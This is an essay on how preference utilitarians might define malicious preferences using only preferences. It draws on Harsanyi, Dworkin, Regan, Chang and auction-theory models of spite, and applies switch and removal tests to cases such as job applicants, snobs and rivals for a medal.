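# Defining malicious preferences in purely preference-based terms

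## What the definition must do without mentioning suffering

A malicious preference is, roughly, a wish for things to go badly for somebody else, held for its own sake. The idea matters most in preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks outcomes by how much they satisfy people's preferences in total. If every preference counts, a torturer's wish to hurt his victim goes into the total alongside the victim's wish to be left alone. Some defenders of the theory have found this unacceptable and proposed leaving such wishes out.

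Excluding malicious preferences requires a definition of them. Preference utilitarians hold that only the satisfaction of preferences matters in itself, so their definition must refer only to preferences. This rules out the obvious definition, that a malicious preference aims at suffering, because suffering is not a preference. The simplest alternative defines a malicious preference as a preference that another person's preference be frustrated. If Ann has a preference about Ben, the definition must state, in terms of what the two of them prefer, when Ann's preference is malicious.

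### Preferences and what satisfies them

Ann prefers one state of affairs to another when she ranks it higher. A state of affairs is any way the world might be, from Ann's having tea this morning to the repeal of a tax. Her preference is satisfied if the state she ranks higher comes about, and frustrated if it does not. Both words refer here to facts about the world, which Ann may never learn, and not to feelings, as they often do in ordinary English. If she wants her novel to find readers after her death and it does, her preference is satisfied even though she is not alive to be pleased. Her preference that her husband be faithful is frustrated if he is secretly having an affair, however contented she feels.

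The economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and he gave everyday reasons for setting feelings aside. He wrote that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself. People who want to get a good job, solve a problem or win a game are arguably after the thing itself more than the pleasure it brings. A theory that counted only the pleasure would misdescribe what they want.

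Preferences also differ in what they are for. Regan's example, in *On Preferences and Promises* (1985), is a man called Jones who wants to go to Chicago because his friend Brown is there. Jones does not know that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. His preference for Chicago is instrumental: he wants to be there because of what it leads to, and he would drop the plan if he heard the news. His preference for seeing Brown may be final, meaning that he wants it for its own sake. (Regan's word is "ultimate".)

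In games, people can want something neither as a means nor as a final end. When Ann plays chess against Ben, she wants him to lose because his loss is part of her victory, not a means to it in the way that a train ride is Jones's means of getting to Chicago. Her preference is constitutive, which means that she wants a thing because it is part of something else she wants. She cannot win unless Ben loses, yet she may have no interest in his defeat apart from winning.

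One person can hold several of these preferences about the same event. Ann may want a job for the salary and also want Ben to be disappointed, for its own sake. A definition of malice therefore has to classify preferences rather than people, so that a theory can count her wish for the job and discard her wish for his disappointment.

### Two states with the same utilities

Preference utilitarianism is a form of welfarism, which Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defined as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it. A utility is a number for how well a person fares. Utilitarians add these numbers up, while other welfarists might look only at the worst-off person. Welfarists can also differ on what the numbers measure. Ng (1990) used "preference welfarism" for a function of people's utilities and "welfare welfarism" for a function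 of their happiness. Malicious preferences are a problem for both, but only preference welfarism is restricted to preferences and so cannot appeal to suffering.

Sen devised a comparison to show what welfarists have to ignore, which Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells. There are two people and three possible states. In state x one of them is rich and the other poor. In state y an egalitarian government has moved some of the wealth from the rich person to the poor one. In state z the government has moved no wealth, but it allows the poor person to torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. Let Ann be poor and Ben rich, and put illustrative numbers on their utilities:

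| | x: no change | y: redistribution | z: torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 15 |

A utilitarian prefers y to x because the total utility is higher, and must therefore prefer z to x by exactly as much. Any rule W that judges a state only by the two utilities must also judge y and z alike, because redistribution (y) and torture (z) both produce (7, 8). Anyone who thinks z is worse than y is relying on something that the utilities do not contain.

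A welfarist can object that the numbers are absurd. Torture does far more damage to its victim than a tax, it is no substitute for food or money, and a government that licensed it would frighten everybody else. On this view, our horror at state z is a response to real torture, whose effects the table leaves out. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher, gave a similar defense against a related example, in which the desire of Nazis to be rid of Jews outweighs the suffering of the Jews. He argued that such cases are far-fetched and that our moral intuitions were never meant for them.

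Part of Chang's answer to Hare is that no bigot needs a fantastically strong desire if there are enough bigots. Suppose n people each gain g from the expulsion of a minority, and the m members of the minority each lose L. Expulsion then increases total satisfaction whenever n is greater than mL/g. Hare can reply that the necessary ratio of bigots to victims will not occur, but this makes the wrongness of persecution depend on that ratio. Giving bigoted preferences less weight does not solve the problem. If a utilitarian multiplies each bigot's gain by a fraction d, the threshold rises to mL/(dg), which is still finite. Only a weight of zero removes the threshold, which is why Chang favours excluding bigoted preferences over discounting them. He also points to realistic cases, such as a close decision on segregation or immigration in which the satisfaction of racist preferences might determine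 the outcome.

A preference utilitarian who excludes malicious preferences is no longer a strict welfarist in Sen's sense. Sen quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that pleasure taken in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself, but remarks that a critic of welfarism does not need so strong a claim. Disregarding such pleasures, or even counting them somewhat less than an equal pleasure from a meal, already treats equal amounts of utility unequally because of their source, which welfarism does not allow. The preference utilitarian may still be able to claim that everything she consults, including whatever she uses to decide on exclusions, is a fact about people's preferences.

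### Harsanyi's list

Harsanyi thought some preferences had to be excluded altogether, because even a fully informed and clear-headed person might want to hurt somebody. He named "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" as the clear cases.

His reason is that everything we owe to other people rests on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards Ann can oblige a third person to help her get what she wants, but no amount of it can oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben out of sheer ill will. Ann remains a member of the moral community, but the part of her personality that harbours the hostile feelings is excluded and has no claim to be considered when utilitarians work out what is best for society.

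This attractive argument explains why a utilitarian might exclude malice without abandoning the spirit of the theory, but it is much less useful for identifying which preferences are malicious. Goodwill towards Ann presumably supports helping her get a job that Ben also wants, although Ben will lose by it. The words "out of sheer ill will" distinguish the two kinds of help, but Harsanyi does not explain how to tell when they apply. His list does not explain it either, because it begins with "such as", which leaves it open-ended, and one of its four members is malice itself. The other three have little in common on their face. A sadist wants others to feel pain, while an envious person minds being behind. Resentment is commonly a response to an injury, and many people think it is sometimes justified.

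Harsanyi seems to have known that something was missing. In a note to the passage, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for the distinction. He adds that a satisfactory theory of it would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but leaves the matter for another occasion. Chang records that by 1988 Harsanyi had decided to exclude every external preference, Ronald Dworkin's term for a preference about what other people get or do. This provides a criterion, but it also excludes Ann's hope that her friends will prosper.

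In the 1982 text, only Harsanyi's verdicts on plain cases are a dependable guide for a definition of malice. The definition ought to agree with him about the sadist, but he merely names envy and resentment, which does little to settle how it should treat them.

### Why suffering cannot be the criterion

Sadism, at least, seems easy to define as an intrinsic preference that there be more suffering. Ann might have this preference in all circumstances or only in some, such as when she thinks the sufferer deserves it. The definition does not require her to take pleasure in the suffering, so it covers the grim avenger as well as the gleeful bully. It excludes the spectator at a bullfight who enjoys the skill and the danger and gives no thought to the bull. Someone whose moral theory already treats suffering as bad in itself could adopt this definition and need no other.

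A preference utilitarian cannot single out the wish that someone suffer, because in her theory suffering has no weight of its own. It matters a great deal, but only because people have strong preferences against it, and poverty, disgrace and the failure of one's life's work matter for the same reason. If she excludes Ann's wish that Ben suffer but keeps Ann's wish that Ben be disgraced, she has to explain the difference, and her theory gives her no way to do so.

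Regan made the same objection to a different proposal of Harsanyi's, that people's preferences should count only as they would be after full information and careful thought. The natural defence is that better-considered preferences bring more enjoyment. Regan replied that philosophers adopted the preference theory because they found theories of good experience inadequate, so they cannot use the quality of experience to decide which preferences to satisfy. The argument applies to malice with little change. It does not prove that a mixed theory is incoherent, since someone could weigh outcomes by preferences and exclude preferences that aim at pain. But that person would then hold that two things matter in themselves, and would have to explain why suffering helps determine which preferences count but not how outcomes are weighed.

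People can be wronged in ways they never feel, which is another reason to leave suffering out of the definition, whatever theory one holds. Suppose Ben has spent years writing a history of his village and has arranged for a library to keep the manuscript after he dies. Ann wants it destroyed. She gains nothing by this and does not care whether he finds out. She wants his wish frustrated simply because it is his. After his funeral, she burns the manuscript. Nobody has suffered and Ann did not want anybody to, so she is not a sadist under the suffering-based definition. Her preference is still clearly malicious, and a definition that refers to frustrating Ben's preference covers it directly.

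A suffering-based definition can also cover preferences that a purely preference-based one excludes. Suppose Ben is a penitent who wants to undergo a painful discipline, including the pain, and Ann wants his pain for its own sake. Her preference fits the suffering-based definition of sadism, but satisfying it frustrates none of Ben's preferences. There may still be something wrong with Ann. If so, a purely preference-based definition will miss it, and its defenders must either accept that loss or argue that it isn't one. They must also accept that wanting to see Ben in agony and wanting to see his football team lose are malicious in the same sense if Ann wants each only to thwart him, and that the two differ only in how much Ben minds.

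### Three readings of "purely preference-based"

The difficulty of the task depends on what information the definition may use. Sen and Williams suggest that a moral principle can be viewed as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information from moral judgment. The phrase "purely preference-based" can be read in three ways, each of which excludes different information.

On the narrowest reading, a definition may use only the order in which people rank states. Suppose Ben wants his band to practise at night and Ann wants it to stop. Their rankings are opposite, and they stay the same whether Ann wants to sleep or wants Ben thwarted, so the definition must treat both cases the same way. Adding more states to the rankings would help. If Ann could have perfect earplugs, she would still mind the band only if she wanted Ben thwarted, and her ranking would show this. But someone would think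 to add the earplugs only if they already had a guess about what Ann wanted.

A wider reading lets the definition use the content of preferences, including any reference to what other people prefer. The definition can then distinguish a wish for quiet from a wish that Ben not get his way, even where the two produce the same ranking. In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They argue that the greater intensity of the second desire need not give it greater moral importance, because it concerns her reading and not his own.

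The widest reading also allows grounds, which are the reasons or feelings behind a preference. Suppose Ann wants Ben's plans to fail, and wants this for its own sake. She might want this because she believes he deserves it after what he did to her sister, or because she cannot stand him. The content of her preference can be the same in both cases, so only the grounds distinguish them. Harsanyi's argument falls under this reading because it depends on ill will and hostile feelings.

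A definition of malice that uses a person's grounds for a preference is not purely preference-based. The strict project is to define malice from the order of preferences alone, or from their order and content. Hatred and beliefs about desert are not rankings of states of affairs, so a definition that needs them explains malice partly by something other than preferences. There is a case for calling such a definition preference-based, though. Chang reports a remark by the political theorist Robert Goodin that information about why individuals want what they want is still very much information about their utilities. Goodin has a point, since consulting Ann's reasons does not bring in an outside standard such as the badness of pain.

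### The cases a definition must sort

In each of the following cases Ann wants something that goes against what Ben wants.

- The sadist: Ann wants Ben in pain, and his wanting it to stop is part of the attraction.
- The job applicant: Ann wants a post that Ben also wants, and only one of them can have it.
- The chess player: Ann wants to beat Ben, who is trying to beat her.
- The envious neighbour: Ann wants Ben to lose his fine new car, though she would not get it.
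- The prude: Ann wants Ben not to read a book that she considers indecent.
- The opponent of slavery: Ann wants Ben to lose the slaves he wants to keep.
- The retaliator: Ann wants Ben to lose something because he first took something from her.
- The parent: Ann stops her small son Ben from running into the road after his ball.

The definition must classify the sadist's preference as malicious. Classifying the preferences of the applicant, the chess player, the opponent of slavery or the parent as malicious would be as bad a failure as missing the sadist's. The neighbour and the retaliator are harder cases, because Harsanyi's list includes envy and resentment but his argument from goodwill does not obviously apply to every instance of either. Ann, the prude, has a wish about Ben's reading that a utilitarian may have good reasons to give less weight or ignore, like those Sen and Williams give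 for Mr A. Those reasons do not show that her wish is malicious, and a definition that does not classify it as malicious does not commit anyone to counting it.

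## Writing the basic definition: wanting another person's preference frustrated

Harsanyi eventually dealt with malice by disregarding all external preferences. This is the broadest filter under consideration, and a definition of malice can start from it because any malicious preference Ann has about Ben is external. However, the filter also excludes many of her kinder preferences, which are external too.

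### Dworkin's external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In the wording that Chang quotes, a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and an external one is for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. Dworkin's example is a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference. He might also favour it out of contempt for black people, which is an external preference, and he could easily have both. A preference utilitarian can use the distinction because it depends on whose goods the preference is about, not on suffering or hatred.

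It also takes no account of whether Ann wants the other person to have more or less. Chang imagines a white man who bears black people no ill will and is even pleased when they succeed, but is more pleased when white people do, because he identifies with them more readily. Dworkin would class this man's preferences as external.

Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, restated external preferences as preferences about the degree to which other people's preferences should be satisfied. This shows the trouble with Dworkin's category, which includes both a benevolent person's preference that the degree be higher and a malicious person's preference that it be lower.

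Regan's main objection was political. Dworkin wanted rights to protect people against laws likely to pass because of external preferences, and he thought that minimum-wage laws were not among them. Regan replied that in a large and varied democracy almost every law draws on external preferences. Minimum-wage laws surely depend on voters who will gain nothing but think the result is fairer. A filter designed to remove malice removes far too much if it also removes these voters' support for low-paid workers.

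Dworkin went further and excluded some preferences about a person's own consumption. In Dworkin's view, an ascetic's preference to consume less so that others can have more is "parasitic" on an external preference. Chang objects that a planner who accepted this would treat the ascetic's restraint as a distortion and try to make him consume more. The same planner would try to reduce the hours environmentalists spend on recycling, since their satisfaction in it would not count. Chang also cites the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's example of an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but does so because she also enjoys pleasing an audience. If that enjoyment did not count, she should not perform.

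### Double counting and undercounting

In 1982, Harsanyi still counted altruistic preferences, which he classed as personal. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), which Chang quotes, he argued that utilitarianism, by its very nature, gives us reason to disregard every external preference, even a kind one.

The best-known argument for such a wide exclusion is that counting external preferences counts some people more than once. Dworkin called it double counting, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Chang also cites, called it "double or rather multiple counting". Suppose a hospital can perform one more operation this week. Ben's preference for having it has a strength of 10, and Carl's has a strength of 12. Ben has three friends, who each have a preference of strength 2 that Ben get what he wants. Carl has no friends. If the hospital counts all preferences,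 Ben gets the operation by 16 to 12. If it counts only personal preferences, Carl gets it by 12 to 10. Dworkin objects that the first method makes Carl's chances depend on how much other people like him.

Ng would instead count the happiness that Ben's friends get from seeing him well, and leave out only their bare concern for his welfare. This makes sense for Ng, who thinks that happiness is what ultimately matters. A preference utilitarian cannot easily do the same, because she does not sort preferences by the happiness that comes with them.

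The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them and so denies them equal concern. Each of Ben's friends has a preference of strength 2 that is ignored, although an equally strong wish for a better hospital canteen would count in full. Chang agrees with Hart that the charge of double counting begs the question. Four people want Ben to have the operation, and the hospital has counted each of them once. Only someone who has already decided that his friends' wishes should not count would see this as counting Ben several times. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. Chang also excludes external preferences, but he does so because they conflict with the equal concern for everyone that motivates utilitarianism.

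Whoever is right about this, the argument from multiple counting applies equally to malicious and kind preferences. Suppose Ann wants, with a strength of 3, Ben not to get what he wants. Counting her preference reduces the case for Ben from 10 to 7, just as counting one friend's increases it from 10 to 12. A utilitarian who excludes Ann's preference as a miscount must therefore exclude the friends' preferences too. One who agrees with Hart about the friends needs some other reason to exclude Ann's preference, and a definition that distinguishes it from theirs.

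Chang also points out that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". If the satisfaction of an external preference can itself be a good, then Ann's wish for Ben to fail is also a wish to enjoy a good of her own, namely his failure. Any external preference can become a personal one in this way. Chang supposes that Dworkin meant something narrower, perhaps only the sensory or physical experiences of the person who has the preference. That would save the distinction, but only by relying on experiences, which a preference theory is supposed to do without.

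Regan's restatement avoids the problem because it does not mention goods. It also suggests narrowing the category to preferences that other people's preferences be satisfied less. One of Dworkin's later examples, a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled, already has this form.

### Wanting frustration for its own sake

In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, defined spite as a "terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions". They were writing about conflict between artificial agents, but their definition applies to any agent that has preferences.

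The definition makes spite a preference rather than an action or a feeling. Ann can be spiteful without ever acting against Ben or enjoying his failure, and ruining his plans by accident does not make her spiteful.

"Terminal" means the same as "final" and excludes instrumental preferences, such as Ann's wish to see Ben frustrated so that she can have a quiet night or a free parking space. Whether a preference is terminal depends on what Ann wants now, not on how she came to want it. Some game theorists have argued that evolution could favour spiteful preferences because a reputation for spite gets people better deals. Even if that explains why Ann is spiteful, her preference is terminal so long as she wants Ben frustrated for its own sake rather than to get better deals.

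"Frustrating" is ambiguous. Ann might want Ben's garden party to fail, or she might want to make it fail herself. A thunderstorm that ruins the party would satisfy only the first preference. If she has the second, the frustration of Ben's preference is arguably constitutive, since it is part of the act she wants to perform. Wanting to do the damage herself doesn't seem to make her preference any less malicious, so a definition should also count a final preference for thwarting Ben as malicious.

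The phrase "others' preferences" makes the definition purely preference-based. The last phrase, "at least under some conditions", extends the definition to people who are spiteful only when something provokes them, such as an injury.

For a single pair of people, the basic definition is then:

> Ann's preference is malicious if it is a final preference that Ben's preference, whatever it is, be frustrated.

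Ann has a frustration preference if she wants Ben's preference, whatever it is, to be frustrated. The words "whatever it is" exclude an opposed preference, where Ann wants the reverse of what Ben wants but would want it regardless of his preference. If Ann wants the window open and Ben wants it shut, getting what she wants will frustrate him, but she would want the window open even if he did too.

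### Two definitions from auction theory

Economists who design auctions have their own reason to define spite precisely, because a bidder who cannot win may still be able to hurt the winner, and an auction that lets her do so may not work as intended.

The definition in Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, uses nothing but the order in which people rank outcomes. Each bidder in their model cares first about what she gets and pays. When two results are the same for her in both respects, she decides between them by a secondary ranking of what happens to everybody else. Write x ≻<sub>B</sub> y if Ben prefers what he gets and pays in x to what he gets and pays in y, and write ≻<sub>A</sub> for Ann's secondary ranking. Ann "cares negatively" about Ben if, for every x and y,

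x ≻<sub>B</sub> y implies y ≻<sub>A</sub> x.

Person A "cares positively" about person B if x ≻<sub>B</sub> y implies x ≻<sub>A</sub> y. Malice and altruism therefore have the same definition except for the direction of one ranking, and Dworkin's category leaves out that direction.

Paes Leme and colleagues look for selling procedures that bidders with hidden secondary goals have no reason to manipulate. They prove that a procedure has this property if and only if honest reporting is best for each bidder's own interests and no bidder can change what others get or pay without changing what she herself gets or pays. They call a procedure that meets the second condition "nonbossy". At first they allow secondary goals of any kind, including a wish that other people's payments come out in round numbers. They then show that the proof requires only that each bidder might care either positively or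 negatively about each of the others.

*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) gives the other definition. Its starting point is Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which the Cellcom group paid 30 percent more than a rival for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive complained that the others had chosen to hurt it. In the paper's model, a bidder's payoff is the value of what she wins minus what she pays. She first maximises her own payoff and, among bids that give her the same payoff, prefers those that lower other bidders' payoffs. A set of bids is a "spite-free" equilibrium if no bidder can change her bid to raise her own payoff, or to make somebody else worse off while keeping her own payoff the same and making nobody better off.

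The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, fails this condition. Suppose the item is worth 100 to Ben and 60 to Ann. If both bid honestly, Ben wins, pays 60 and has a payoff of 40. If Ann knows Ben's bid, she can raise hers to 99. She still loses and pays nothing, but Ben's payoff falls to 1.

Aradhye and colleagues' main result is that very few ways of selling a single item are immune to this. They consider procedures in which an honest bidder never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. Among these, honest bidding is a spite-free equilibrium only under threshold mechanisms, in which the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price until somebody accepts. A losing bidder cannot hurt the winner because her bid has no effect on the winner's price. Paes Leme and colleagues arrived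 at essentially the same class for a single item. If the seller also insists on treating all bidders alike, or on never selling to anyone but the highest bidder, the only remaining procedure never sells the item. Threshold mechanisms lose less when there are many similar bidders, since the seller can then ask for nearly the highest value that anybody might have and still expect to find a buyer. For several items, Aradhye and colleagues have only partial results. If the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last, allocating them one at a time in a fixed order, with a fixed threshold for each bidder, is also immune.

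These results show that even a very weak form of spite can matter, but neither definition is quite what a preference utilitarian needs. Everybody in an auction wants a higher payoff, so wanting Ben to have a lower payoff is equivalent to wanting his preference frustrated, and the models don't need to distinguish them. The definition of caring negatively takes Ben's ranking as given and tests whether Ann's is the reverse, without considering what she would want if his preferences were different. A frustration preference passes this test, but an opposed preference can pass it too.

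### The switch test

To tell an opposed preference from a frustration preference, we can reverse what Ben wants, hold everything else fixed, and see whether Ann's ranking reverses too. We will call this the switch test.

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a western and a musical. Ben wants the western, and Ann says she prefers the musical. She might simply like musicals, or she might want Ben not to get his way. The table adds a third case for comparison, in which Ann wants Ben to have whatever he prefers.

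| What Ann cares about | Her choice if Ben prefers the western | Her choice if Ben prefers the musical |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a musical | musical | musical |
| Frustrating Ben's preference | musical | western |
| Satisfying Ben's preference | western | musical |

In the first column of choices, the Ann who likes musicals and the Ann who wants Ben frustrated choose the same film. They differ only in the last column, where Ben has changed his mind and wants the musical. The malicious Ann no longer chooses it, but the Ann who likes musicals still does, so her preference was merely opposed to his.

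"Hold all else fixed" covers Ann's beliefs as well as the films. Perhaps she has noticed that anything Ben likes bores her. If he switches to the musical, she will switch to the western, but only because she now expects the musical to be dull. To apply the test, we have to suppose that her opinion of the two films stays the same while his preference changes.

A different problem is that mixed motives can hide malice from someone who looks only at choices. Suppose that Ann likes musicals with strength t and wants to frustrate Ben with strength f. When Ben prefers the western, choosing the musical also frustrates him, so Ann favours it by t + f. When Ben prefers the musical, only the western would frustrate him, so she favours the musical by t − f. Her choice reverses only if f is greater than t. With t = 5 and f = 2, she chooses the musical either way, and someone who looked only at her choices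 would conclude that she had no malice. But her margin drops from 7 to 3, and half of that drop is the strength of her preference for frustrating Ben. The test should therefore apply to each of Ann's preferences separately, or to how strongly she favours an option, and not just to what she chooses.

### The snob

A person can also pass the switch test without any malice. Suppose Ann is a snob who thinks Ben's taste in clothes is always bad. She wants to wear whatever he dislikes, for its own sake. Ben likes grey coats and dislikes brown ones, so Ann wants a brown coat. If his taste were reversed, she would want a grey one. Her ranking follows his in reverse, as the malicious film-goer's does.

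But Ann does not care whether Ben gets what he wants. If he buys a grey coat and enjoys wearing it, she does not mind, and may even be glad, since it keeps the difference between them visible. She uses his dislikes to decide what to wear, which need not frustrate any of his preferences.

The case is harder if Ben cares what other people wear and wants Ann not to wear brown, because she then cannot get what she wants without frustrating him. To see whether she is malicious, suppose that Ben still thinks brown coats are ugly but stops caring what other people wear. If Ann is a snob, she still wants her brown coat, because Ben still dislikes it. If she wanted the coat in order to frustrate him, she no longer has that reason to want it.

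The switch test can therefore rule out malice but cannot establish it. If Ann's preference would stay the same when Ben's was reversed, it is not a frustration preference. If hers would reverse too, it depends on his, but not necessarily because she wants his frustrated. The basic definition correctly excludes the snob because it refers to the content of what Ann wants. As a snob, she wants to wear something Ben dislikes, but she doesn't want his preference to be frustrated. A definition that said only "Ann's ranking is the reverse of Ben's and would remain so if his changed" would wrongly include her.

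### What the basic definition leaves open

The basic definition leaves open how many of Ben's preferences Ann must want frustrated. Suppose she wants him to miss a promotion because he wants to get it, but would be sorry if his marriage failed. Paes Leme and colleagues would not say that she cares negatively about him, because their condition requires her to reverse his whole ranking. That is reasonable in an auction, where only an item and some money are at stake. In ordinary life almost no one would meet the condition, since few people want every one of another person's wishes to fail. It seems better to require only that Ann want one of Ben's wishes to fail. We can then apply the switch test to the promotion alone, by asking whether Ann would want Ben promoted if he wanted to stay in his present job.

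A definition of malice must also specify whether it needs a particular target. "Others' preferences" could refer to Ben's, those of a group's members, or anybody's at all. The two auction models differ on this. Suppose Ann can do something that costs Ben 10 and gains Carl 4, at no cost to herself. If she cares negatively about Ben in the sense of Paes Leme and colleagues, she wants to do it, whatever happens to Carl. Aradhye and colleagues would not count it as spiteful, because it makes somebody better off. They also consider a harsher bidder, who will hurt one rival even if another gains, and find that the same selling procedures withstand this bidder too, so an auctioneer need not choose between the two definitions.

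A moral theorist has more reason to choose, because a general wish to frustrate people runs into conflicts. If Ben and Carl want opposite things, Ann cannot frustrate one without satisfying the other, so she needs an order of priority. Paes Leme and colleagues describe a bidder with such an order, who wants her major competitor to pay as much as possible and considers her minor competitor only to break ties. A wish aimed at Ben alone avoids these conflicts, but it can cause a different problem if Ben has the same attitude to Ann, because each preference then refers to the other. Even so, the definition should not require a named target. Someone who slashes the tyres of whichever car is parked outside, purely so that its owner will not get home, is malicious without knowing who the owner is.

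It also matters how much Ann is willing to give up. In both auction models her spite is only a tie-breaker, and she would not pay a penny to indulge it. Aradhye and colleagues defend this on the ground that shareholders do not usually accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. Earlier models of spiteful bidding had assumed that bidders maximise a weighted difference between their own profit and their rivals'. With two bidders we can write this as

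U<sub>A</sub> = (1 − α)u<sub>A</sub> − αu<sub>B</sub>,

where u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> are the two payoffs and α measures Ann's spite. If α is 1/4, she will give up 1 of her own payoff whenever this costs Ben more than 3.

This difference matters to a utilitarian who wants to exclude malicious preferences. If we measure a preference's strength by what its holder would sacrifice for it, a pure tie-breaker has no measurable strength and adds nothing to the total, whether or not we exclude it. Only preferences that people would sacrifice something for can outweigh a victim's. A definition of malice modelled on tie-breaking would therefore miss the preferences that the exclusion was meant to remove. But if the definition required a willingness to sacrifice something, Ann would not count as malicious, merely because her ill will was weak. The basic definition should cover both kinds of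 preference.

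## Separating malice from competition and rivalry

In any competition between Ann and Ben, Ann wants an outcome that frustrates Ben. This does not make her malicious on the basic definition, which requires her to want his frustration for its own sake. But Ben's loss can be related to her goal in several ways, some much harder to distinguish from malice than others. If they apply for the same job, his rejection is a side effect of her success, but if she sabotages his application, his rejection is a means to it. If she seeks status, she wants to be ahead of Ben, and lowering his status is one way to do that. If they play chess, she wants to win, and his defeat is part of winning.

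### The job applicant and the saboteur

Suppose Ann and Ben both apply for the only vacant post at a small museum. Ann wants the salary and the work. If the museum appoints her it must reject Ben, but his rejection adds nothing to her pay or her work. The removal test checks whether Ann would still want Ben's loss if she could get what she is after without it. Suppose the museum finds the money for a second, identical post and appoints them both. If Ann is content, she never wanted Ben's rejection for its own sake, but if she would still like the museum to turn him away, she wanted something besides the job.

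Rawls (1999) used the same distinction in *A Theory of Justice* to criticise Freud's suggestion that the sense of justice grows out of envy and jealousy. Children who compete for their parents' affection have opposed interests, but Rawls denied that having opposed interests and pursuing one's own good amounts to envy.

Now suppose Ann learns that the museum prefers Ben, and deletes his application from its computer. Unlike the honest applicant, she plans to get the post by having Ben rejected. She is behaving much worse, but the removal test gives the same result, because she would have left his application alone if the museum had already offered her a post. Her preference for his rejection is instrumental, so it is not malicious, however dishonest the deletion was. Honest people have such preferences too, as when an applicant who hears that she is second on the list hopes that Ben oversleeps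 on the day of his interview.

A utilitarian loses little by classifying Ann's preference for Ben's rejection as non-malicious. Ben's loss still counts in full against her sabotage, and so does the damage to everyone who relies on fair appointments. Ann's wish for his rejection also adds nothing to the total beyond her wish for the post. If it did, she could give her own wishes more weight just by devising a plan with more steps.

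The removal test depends on a guess about what Ann wants. Suppose she gets the second post and still wants Ben rejected. Perhaps she wanted to be the museum's only curator, because she likes to make decisions alone. We would then have to repeat the test with Ben in an equally good post at another museum. If Ann is content at any stage, Ben's loss was not what she wanted. Otherwise, we can conclude that she is malicious only to the extent that we have ruled out other things she might have wanted.

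American courts faced a similar problem when people complained that a competitor had set up in business only to ruin them. *Disinterested Malevolence as an Actionable Wrong* (Duport, 1953) traces the doctrine they developed, which is named after a phrase of the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. It makes a person liable for the damage done by an otherwise lawful act if the motive was malice "unmixed with any other". In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), a barber alleged that a rich banker had opened a rival barber shop and steered customers to it solely to destroy his business. The court held that these allegations, if true, were grounds for a claim. In *Beardsley v. Kilmer* (1923), the founders of a newspaper had wanted revenge on a rival paper for its articles about them, but New York's highest court rejected the claim against them because they had also wanted to run a genuine business. The judges did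 not want everyone who started a business to have to convince a jury that spite had played no part. A utilitarian can be less lenient about mixed motives, because she can count the founders' wish for a successful newspaper and discard their wish for revenge.

### Four outcomes and a fifth

Rivalry is harder to separate from malice than ordinary competition is, because a rival does not want to share. Suppose a gardening society can give a medal to both Ann and Ben, to either of them, or to neither. Edward's *On the definition of jealousy and other emotions* recounts how the philosopher Robert Nozick defined jealousy, envy, spite and competitiveness by how a person ranks these four possibilities. The definitions below are simpler. If Ann is a competitor, she values only her own medal, at 2. If she is a rival, she values her medal at 1, being ahead of Ben at 1, and being behind him at −1. If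 she is malicious, she values her medal at 2 and loses 1 if Ben, who wants a medal, gets one.

| | Only Ann gets a medal | Both do | Neither does | Only Ben does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Malicious person | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The competitor is as happy to share as to win alone, so she passes the removal test. The rival and the malicious person would both rather nobody had a medal than that Ben alone had one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* calls the "envious preference". They also rank all four outcomes in the table the same way and with the same strength of preference, so even exact measurements of Ann's preferences among these outcomes could not show which of the two she was.

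A fifth outcome separates rivalry from malice. Suppose Ann alone has won a medal, and thieves then steal Ben's bicycle. If Ann is only a rival, she gains nothing from the theft, because she was already ahead of Ben and their rivalry was never about bicycles. A malicious Ann is pleased, because Ben wanted to keep his bicycle. In general, we can test for malice by asking whether Ann wants Ben to suffer a further loss when he is already behind.

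Edward's main objection to Nozick is that a ranking does not show why somebody has it, and this applies to the fifth outcome as well. In his example, Clarissa and Sabrina are twins who often dress alike. Clarissa wants both of them to have a triangle on their foreheads, and she prefers this to only Sabrina having one. She is indifferent between being the only one with a triangle and neither of them having one, because she cares equally about triangles and about looking the same. These are exactly the preferences by which Nozick defined jealousy, but Clarissa isn't jealous. Similarly, Ann might welcome the theft of Ben's bicycle because its brakes squeal outside her window every morning. To rule this out, we would have to ask whether she would still welcome the theft if she couldn't hear the brakes.

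### Wanting the largest possible lead

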